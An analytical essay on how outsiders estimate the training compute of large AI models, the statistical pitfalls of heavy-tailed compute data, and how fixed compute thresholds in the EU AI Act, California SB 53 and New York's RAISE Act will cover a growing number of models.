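If a developer publishes the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), training compute is about six times their product (C ≈ 6ND). Otherwise, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware, but they often have to guess the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the hardware reached. For OpenAI's image model iGPT-L, Epoch AI assumed 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, so the true figure could be two thirds higher.

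For GPT-4, even the training hardware and duration come from second-hand reports. Epoch gives its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP as an example of its "Speculative" category, in which estimates may be off by a factor of 31. Taken literally, this puts GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's.

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who was told by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From comments like this, Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

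When there is too little information about hardware or cost, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the new model's score and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI removed some of the models with known compute from the data, fitted the curves again and estimated the removed models' compute. In the last three rows, it removed all the Llama 3 models at once.

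| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
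| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, but the 90% interval extends to 5.0. It puts Qwen 2.5 72B and the middle Llama model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although both used less than that.

Estimates of compute based on benchmark scores have large errors because scores rise slowly with compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on the hardest set of GPQA questions rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. A model that scores four points higher because of better training data would appear to have used about twice as much compute as it did. Near a perfect score, the curve is almost flat, so a small difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

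Epoch tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because more efficient training methods would have made the estimate too high. It also gave none for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer. Epoch warns against using the imputed figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

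Video models had no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared viewers' preferences. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI and Google also had plenty of chips, so Epoch concluded that both models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. This method can place a model above a threshold but can't measure how far above.

Independent estimates can change just as much. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, one such outsider, then lowered his guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series from 650 to 450 billion active parameters, and from 120 to 60 training tokens per parameter, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.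 Neither change is dramatic by itself, but together they reduce the compute estimated by the 6ND formula by a factor of about four, from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Errors of this size also inflate record-high compute estimates. If ten models used the same compute, and the estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the highest estimate will typically be about three times the true value (author's calculation).

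### Missing models

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A study of notable models with known compute therefore covers at most about a quarter of the models above 10^23 FLOP.

The notability criteria mostly exclude small models, which makes the typical model look larger than it is. Missing compute estimates are a bigger problem for totals and records, because the leading developers have been publishing fewer details.

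Kumar and Manning suggest compensating for the missing small models by lowering k, the gradient in their allocation law. With k = 0.5, models within one order of magnitude of the largest would account for 68% of the compute instead of 90%. They don't know how large the correction should be, and it doesn't account for missing large models. The forecasts they publish for k between 0.7 and 0.9 are identical to those for an unrelated scenario, presumably by mistake, so the effect of a moderate correction is unclear.

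New models also take time to enter the database. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models within two weeks of release and others during periodic literature reviews. A small model may take years to gather enough citations to count as notable. The most recent year therefore looks more top-heavy than it was, and Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because small models were noticeably scarce in the data.

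This delay can look like growth. Suppose a year's models are spread log-uniformly over four orders of magnitude, so the median is two orders below the largest. If the smaller half isn't in the database yet, the measured median will be only one order below the largest, which is ten times too high. Anyone who compares it with the median of a complete earlier year will overestimate growth by the same factor.

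Public datasets omit models that companies never reveal. Epoch thinks the largest models at any given time are probably public, but companies release even these some time after training. If that delay is six months and the frontier grows 4.6-fold a year, the largest public model will be about half the size of the largest that exists. Companies also sometimes announce models before they finish training them. Epoch's list included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while Meta was still training it.

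### AlphaGo and the removal of outliers

Researchers also leave out some large models on purpose, most often the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI excluded from its 2024 growth estimate. Whether leaving a model out is reasonable depends on what the researchers want to estimate.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues normally removed only unusually small models. They excluded 5 of 123 models because the logarithm of each one's compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models from about the same time. They kept the large ones because they wanted to study the models that push the boundaries of the field. Their main result, that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, is the same with all 98 remaining models from that period as it is without the 21 they classified as large-scale.

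The trend in record-setting models is less robust, and here Sevilla and colleagues did leave out the two Go programs. The record doubled every 7.5 months between 2016 and 2022 without them, compared with every 8.5 months (according to the paper's table) or every 12 months (according to its text) with them. Leaving them out also increased the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because some later models set a record only if AlphaGo Zero is excluded. The straight-line trend then explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%, so the frontier looked much more predictable than it had been.

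Kumar and Manning removed the entire AlphaGo family and cited that paper as a precedent, although it kept those models by default. They also discounted 2018, when one image-recognition model used 78% of the year's compute, and assumed that the largest model's future share would stay between 5% and 50%. Their forecast therefore rules out a repeat of 2018, even though that year is one of only seven in their data. For the same total compute, a model with a 78% share would use more than one and a half times as much compute as the largest model the forecast allows.

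Leaving out the Go programs makes sense for estimating how fast most developers increase their compute, because one company's spending on a board game is weak evidence about that. A method based on medians would also reduce the programs' influence, without deleting any data. But a regulator estimating how large the next record could be needs to know how far ahead of everyone else a single company might get. AlphaGo Zero is one of the few cases that help answer this. It came out in 2017, and GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute. Without AlphaGo Zero in the data, a regulator might conclude that no company ever gets three years ahead.

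### Estimating the tail from a few large models

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, tries to learn about future extremes from the largest values so far. The simplest tool is the Hill estimator. It assumes that values above some threshold u follow a power law and estimates the exponent α from the n values above u:

α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)].

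*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) recommends an equivalent formula over the common practice of drawing a straight line through a histogram on logarithmic axes. In its test on 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 1.5, the formula gave 1.50, while straight lines through two versions of the histogram gave 0.39 and 0.19. (These figures are 1 lower than the paper's, because its exponent describes the density.) Both straight-line estimates wrongly imply that the mean is infinite.

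The standard error of the Hill estimate is about α̂/√n. With 15 models, the relative error is 1/√15, or 26%, and reducing it to 10% would take 100 models. The formula gives the following results for the 25 models with estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list (author's own calculation).

| Models used | Threshold u (FLOP) | α̂ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 largest | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
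| 15 largest | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| 10 largest | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.60 | 0.51 |

An α of 0.96 implies an infinite mean, while the other two values imply a finite one. The standard errors are too large to tell which is right, and they don't account for errors in the compute estimates.

A bigger problem is that the formula produces an α for any data, even data that don't follow a power law. For the 14 models from 2024 alone, it gives 1.42. A log-uniform distribution from 10^25 FLOP up to the size of that year's largest model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would give about 1.50, although it allows no models above that size. Clauset and colleagues warn that the estimate doesn't show when the fit is bad. They also note that a density as flat as 1/x, like the log-uniform's, requires a different estimator.

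The generalised Pareto distribution avoids assuming a power law. For many kinds of distribution, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold roughly follow

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and if it is negative, there is an upper limit at u + β/|ξ|. One can therefore let the data decide between the three, but this takes a lot of data. With 15 models and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is about 0.26, so the 90% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.42 and includes all three.

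Clauset and colleagues propose a test in three steps. The first is to estimate α and the threshold above which the power law applies. The second is to measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and compare it with the gaps in simulated data that do follow the fitted power law. If at most 10% of the simulations have a gap as large as the real one, they reject the power law. The third is to compare the power law with an alternative such as the lognormal by adding up

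ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)

over all the data, where p₁ and p₂ are the two densities. A positive total favours the first distribution and a negative total the second, but only if the total is large compared with its random variation.

The data for the 14 models from 2024 are about 12 times more likely under a log-uniform distribution than under the best-fitting power law (author's own calculation). The log-uniform ends at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of Gemini Ultra, the record holder at the time. But each model's contribution to this ratio varies so much that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if both distributions fitted equally well. Distinguishing a power law from a wide lognormal would be even harder, because the two curves are nearly the same over the 0.6 orders of magnitude that the 14 models cover. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*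 (2007) states more generally that there is "no silver bullet" for showing that data follow a power law.

### When the distribution moves

All these methods assume that the values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so growth over time can look like a heavy tail. Grok-3 used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, but it came out 23 months later, and fivefold annual growth would account for the whole difference. This is probably one reason α̂ is 0.96 for all 25 models on Epoch's list but 1.42 for those from 2024.

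The usual remedy is to analyse each model's distance from a trend line, as Epoch AI did for its histogram, but the result depends on the growth rate assumed. Grok-3 is as large as GPT-4 relative to a frontier that grows fivefold a year, but 1.5 times as large if the frontier grows fourfold. Year-to-year changes in the distribution's shape also remain after the trend is removed. The models are still not independent, since a company that sees a competitor train a very large model may decide to train one too.

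A forecast also has to add the trend back. If it assumes growth of 4.6-fold a year but actual growth is 3.6-fold, its estimate of the frontier three years out will be about double the true value, even if the distribution around the trend is right.

### The part of the mean that samples miss

Averages have a further problem, because most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution contain none of the rare giants. For a power law with α above 1, the share of the true mean that comes from values larger than the typical maximum of n draws is about

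n^(−(α−1)/α).

| α | Share missing with 40 models | Share missing with 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (the 80/20 rule) | 60% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 3% |

Taleb and Cirillo's solution is to calculate the mean from the fitted tail and a known upper limit, so that it includes values that have not occurred yet. The same method can be applied to Epoch's list (author's own calculation). The 25 models average 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^25 without Grok-3. If the upper limit is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the largest data center of late 2026 could do in 100 days, a power law with α = 0.96 between 10^25 and that limit has a mean of 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third more than the sample average.

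The 90% interval for α runs from 0.65 to 1.28, which corresponds to means from 1.5 × 10^26 down to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The fitted tail also mixes models from different years, and the upper limit rises much faster than the one in Taleb and Cirillo's work on wars. With only 25 models, the method mainly shows how uncertain the mean is.

### Figures a regulator can report

Medians and other quantiles are much safer than means. The median of the 25 models with estimates is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing Grok-3 lowers it by only 6%. The other eight models on the list have no estimate, but the median of all 33 must lie between 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, if all eight are below it, and 3.6 × 10^25, if all eight are above it. A regulator could report this range without guessing the size of any of the eight. The mean has no such upper bound, since a single undisclosed model could be larger than all the others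 combined. Plotting the quantiles on a logarithmic scale keeps both the typical models and the largest ones visible.

The top few models' share of total compute shows how concentrated it is. In 2024, the three largest models with estimates accounted for 35% of the compute on Epoch's list. Three other models from that year have no estimate. If each of them used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the top three's share would be 32%. If one used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other two used 5 × 10^25 each, it would be 49%. This share therefore needs a range too, and it is best calculated separately for each year.

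A compute record needs a date, because at 4.6-fold growth a year the record doubles every five and a half months. Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP was the highest estimate for any publicly known model as of February 2025, but calling Grok-3 "the largest model in the world" would assume that no company had a larger one in private.

Each estimate should also come with its own range, particularly near a legal threshold. Suppose a regulator estimates a model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the error on a logarithmic scale follows a bell curve. If the 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction, as it is for Epoch's "Confident" estimates, the probability that the model is above 10^25 FLOP is 73%. The probability falls to 61% with a factor of 10 and to 58% with a factor of 31.

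## Fixed thresholds and the number of models above them

The 10^25 threshold comes from the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission of any model above the threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Unless it succeeds, it must assess and mitigate the model's risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

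New York and California set the threshold ten times higher. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold. This definition follows California's SB 53. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 to align the two laws, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

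*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, reports that a third state law and a draft federal bill contain the same figure.

| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26 | revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | signed in September 2025 |
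| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | draft in the House of Representatives |

The state thresholds follow President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold. GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, had used about a fifth of that by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok-3 crossed the threshold less than a year and a half later.

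### Two forecasts

In April 2025, about 30 publicly known models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast how quickly these counts would grow, as did Epoch AI, but the two forecasts started from different quantities.

Kumar and Manning start with all AI compute, including what is used to run models for customers. Total training compute in the Notable Models dataset grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean forecast that AI compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight and get 4.1-fold growth. They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divide the training compute among models using their allocation law. They run the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn values for the growth rate, the gradient k and the largest model's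 share, and use the middle 90% of the results as their intervals.

Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It then uses its histogram of past models to assign the projected models sizes relative to the largest run, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

The table gives the median forecasts for the total number of models released so far, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets.

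| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 |

Epoch also describes a conservative and an aggressive scenario, both more extreme. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest computing cluster and only three models a year come near the frontier. About 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and about 80 models exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030. Epoch's 80% intervals within each scenario leave out uncertainty about investment and the number of models, so the range between scenarios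 is a better guide to how wrong the median could be.

Kumar and Manning's intervals are also too narrow, because they don't allow for small models missing from the dataset. Lowering k to between 0.5 and 0.7 to correct for this raises their median count of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359, above the top of the published interval. The median for 10^26 FLOP rises less, from 81 to 113, because models that large are less likely to be missing.

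In Epoch's forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, the main source of uncertainty changes over time. At first, the forecast depends heavily on how many models use nearly as much training compute as the largest run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because the frontier is far above the threshold and most of the models that exceed the threshold are well below the frontier. By that point, the total number of models released matters much more.

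### How the forecasts have held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method was fitted to data that included those years, and in four of the comparisons both the count and the forecast were exactly zero. Some median forecasts were also far off. In 2021, for example, 19 models came within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, but the median forecast was 9.

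They left 2024 out of the fit and forecast a total of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, while Epoch's list at the time had 24. But they had set the size of 2024's largest model to its known value, so a good part of the forecast came from 2024 data.

Epoch's test is stricter because it withholds the later data. Using data up to 2022, its method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of 5 across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 17 models from 2024 above 10^25 FLOP, so an error of 5 at that threshold would be almost a third of the count. The test extended the past trend in training compute directly, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the investment forecasts behind the published projection.

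Epoch AI's latest list, from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Twelve of them came out in the first half of 2025, a slightly faster pace than the 22 that Kumar and Manning expected for the whole year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026.

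Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than were forecast. Besides Grok-3, they include xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26. None of the seven highest estimates in Our World in Data's December note is for an Anthropic model. If Epoch still estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, as it did in mid-2025, those seven must be at least as high, so at least eight models exceed 10^26.

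Eight is a minimum, because about half of the notable models have no estimate. But there are reasons to think the true number is below the forecasts of 24 and 30. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says that AI companies are using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. That compute counts towards a company's total but doesn't make any single model larger.

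Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would be above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval from zero to five. No model's estimated compute reaches that threshold, though GPT-6 Astra's is only 6% below it.

Even a perfect count of training runs could differ from the number of models the laws cover. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and its further-trained version, DeepSeek-R1, as one model. EU guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. New York requires a new transparency report for any substantially modified version of a frontier model. These rules could make the legal count higher than the forecasts. Exclusions could make it lower. For example, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China.

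### Why the total accelerates (author's own calculation)

Both forecasts have more models crossing a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The equal-count pattern explains why. Suppose developers release λ models a year in each order of magnitude below the frontier, and the frontier rises by g orders of magnitude a year. T years after the frontier crosses a threshold, the threshold is gT orders of magnitude below it. New models then cross the threshold at a rate of

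λ × g × T per year,

and the total so far is

N = ½ × λ × g × T².

The total number of models above the threshold therefore grows with the square of the time since the crossing, so it quadruples when that time doubles.

Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude, each year's number of new models above a fixed threshold should be about 15 × 0.61, or 9, higher than the year before. Their medians for 10^25 FLOP follow this pattern closely.

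| Year | Total above 10^25 | New that year | Increase in new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | | |
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 10 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 8 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 8 |

For 10^26 FLOP, the increases are 10, 6 and 11, which also average 9. The formula gets the total number of models about right, too. GPT-4 crossed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, so T is 5.8 years at the end of 2028 and the formula gives an N of 154, compared with the published median of 165.

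The agreement is partly built in, because the forecasts use the allocation law from which the equal-count pattern follows. Past counts provide a more independent check. In the Notable Models dataset, the total above 10^23 FLOP was 2 in 2020, 9 in 2021, 29 in 2022 and 54 in 2023. The number of new models a year therefore went from 7 to 20 to 25, rising by 13 and then by 5, again 9 on average. Two increases are not much evidence, and the numbers depend on the dataset. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which isn't limited to notable models, lists more than 40 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, compared with 25 in the Notable Models dataset.

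Growth with the square of time is slower than exponential growth. Kumar and Manning's total above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028, even though more models cross the threshold that year than in 2025. A regulator who extrapolated the early doubling would expect 368 models by the end of 2028 instead of 165. One who assumed that 22 new models would cross every year, as in 2025, would expect only 111.

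The pattern ends once even the smallest new models exceed the threshold. If a year's models span four orders of magnitude in compute, this happens about six and a half years after the frontier crosses the threshold. After that, the number of new models above the threshold each year grows only if developers release more models. Epoch's median scenario moves in this direction, since 10^26 FLOP is a frontier amount in 2025 and an average amount in 2030.

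Epoch's total grows faster than the square of time because its scenario has more models in the lower orders of magnitude. Of the 162 notable models it expects in 2030, 11 are within one order of magnitude of the largest run. If the other 151 were spread evenly over the next four orders of magnitude, there would be about 38 models in each. As the frontier moves further above a fixed threshold, the threshold falls in denser parts of the distribution.

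### How errors in compute estimates change the count (author's own calculation)

If every estimate were twice the true value, the count would include four or five models a year that were actually below the threshold, because a factor of two is 0.30 orders of magnitude and there are 15 models per order of magnitude. A tenfold error, the range that Our World in Data gives for Epoch's "Likely" estimates, would move 15 models a year across the threshold if it affected all of them in the same direction.

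The number of misplaced models is about the same at any threshold well below the frontier, but they make up a larger share of the count when fewer models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and a twofold error would change that number by less than a tenth. They expect only 7 above 10^26 in 2025, and the same error could remove more than half of them. Counts near the frontier are the most sensitive to error, and lawmakers have these counts when they choose a new threshold.

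Random errors in the estimates mostly cancel in the count of models above the threshold. If estimates scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of a factor of two, about 1.8 models a year will appear above the threshold when they are below it, and about as many will appear below it when they are above. The count would be nearly right, but the list would wrongly include about two models a year and omit about two others. This is harmless for a forecast, but not for a law that places duties on the developer of each listed model.

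The errors may not be random, though, since Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate its compute. Developers know how much compute they used and notify the Commission, so the Commission may have a much better count than outsiders do.

### Does policy assume a bell curve?

The argument that AI policy treats training compute as if it followed a bell curve has four premises:

1. Models differ in training compute by many orders of magnitude, and the largest ones grow several-fold a year.
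2. In such a population, the number of models above a threshold today is a poor guide to the number a few years from now.
3. Lawmakers chose their thresholds as if that number would stay small, which would be a sensible expectation for something like height.
4. A threshold that covers many more models than lawmakers expected works badly.

The data on spread and growth are strong enough to support the opening premise even if individual estimates are off by a factor of three, because the spread covers four orders of magnitude.

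The claim about poor guidance is also right, but mainly because of growth. The wide spread of models slows the rise in the share of new models above a fixed threshold. If all models released in a year were within a factor of two of one another, a much narrower distribution than the real one, then with the frontier growing 4.1-fold a year, a fixed threshold would go from covering none of the new models to covering all of them in about six months. With models spread over four orders of magnitude, this takes six and a half years. A threshold would stay useful for decades if the distribution stayed in place, as that of height nearly does, whatever its shape. It would therefore be more accurate to criticize policy for assuming a stationary distribution than for assuming a bell curve.

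The premise that lawmakers relied on normal-distribution statistics is the weakest. The definitions in Article 51 and the RAISE Act set a number of operations and use no average, standard deviation or rule about outliers. If a mistaken assumption about the distribution influenced these laws, it must have been the expectation that a threshold covering a handful of models would keep covering only a handful.

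Some evidence suggests that people working on California's SB 53 thought of its fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the frontier as roughly the same thing. A California Legislature committee analysis says that the bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development". The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) say that models from smaller companies or models "behind the frontier" may become dangerous in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. This finding makes most sense if its drafters equated the threshold with the frontier, because a fixed threshold will cover models behind the frontier without any new legislation once the frontier is far enough above it.

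Commentators have made a similar mistake. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets SB 53's threshold because it is "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 exceeded the threshold more than half a year before the governor signed the law, and that GPT-4 was less than one order of magnitude below it in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation writes that lawmakers meant the threshold to capture a handful of systems, not a couple of hundred.

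However, the AI Act and SB 53 both provide for later review of their definitions, so their drafters can't have expected the thresholds to stay right forever. The evidence supports the more modest claim that some of the people who wrote and explained these laws pictured a small group at the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 7 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 81 at the end of 2028, so the threshold fits that picture much better at the earlier date.

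### A rising count may be intended

Whether covering more models than expected is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon. It would not become safer by 2028 just because larger models existed, and if 80 other models could do the same, people would have more ways to get that help. A law that requires a licence to store more than a tonne of explosives doesn't become outdated when more companies store that much. If the threshold is meant to control dangerous capabilities, the growing count is a reason to hire more inspectors, and raising the threshold would exempt models that are as dangerous as before.

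New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition doesn't depend on how a model compares with others. The EU's partly does, because the European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act describe systemic risks as risks from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, was among the most advanced in 2023, but it would be almost two orders of magnitude below GPT-6 Astra in 2026. *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, published by the Commission, now lists the threshold as under review.

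Kumar and Manning also think the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the frontier depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute amount of compute or from its being ahead of other models. They worry that the growing number of models could strain regulators and burden too many developers. Governments could respond by hiring more staff and easing duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models. The Center for Data Innovation calls covering too many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

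Counting models overstates a regulator's work, though, because some duties apply to each developer rather than each model. In New York, a large developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, but it needs only one safety framework for all of them, which it must review once a year. The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. If most new models above a threshold come from companies that already have a framework, a regulator's work will grow more slowly than the number of models.

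The explosives comparison is also imperfect because a tonne of explosives does the same damage every year, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. If danger rises with capability, increasingly dangerous models can stay below a fixed threshold even as more models exceed it. A law meant to track absolute danger would then have to lower its threshold over time.

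## Whether the most compute means the most capability and risk

A compute threshold works as a safety measure only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and more dangerous. The link between compute and capability is strong when models differ by several orders of magnitude in compute, but much weaker when they are within a factor of ten of each other. There is hardly any data on how capability turns into harm.

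### Compute as a first filter

Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, as in Denain's results on GPQA. The relationship is even more regular for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute if developers divide the compute well between parameters and data.

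*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best single measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate it before training starts, they can't easily cut it without losing capability, and small developers automatically fall below the threshold. But Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to decide which models to evaluate. The evaluations would then determine what precautions a developer has to take.

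A first filter only needs to sort models roughly. Suppose developers differ in efficiency, the capability they get from each FLOP, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its efficiency, and we can use it to measure capability. The table shows how often a model would be more capable than one trained with more compute (author's own calculation).

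| Larger model's advantage in training compute | Chance that the smaller model is more capable |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 19% |
| 10-fold | 7% |
| 100-fold | 0.15% |

The factor of 3 is an assumption, but any similar value gives the same pattern. Ranking models by compute is almost always correct when comparing one at 10^24 FLOP with one at 10^26, but it is often wrong when comparing models at 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

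An evaluation can correct the mistake when a compute threshold catches a harmless model, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses may never be evaluated. The strongest evidence against a particular threshold is therefore a highly capable model below it.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post on X on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many of these models took considerably less, and some had pushed the frontier of capability. According to IT之家, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

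Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published a longer article the same day. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan claims in it that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

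Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that You estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company can therefore be among the world's largest users of compute without having a model above the threshold.

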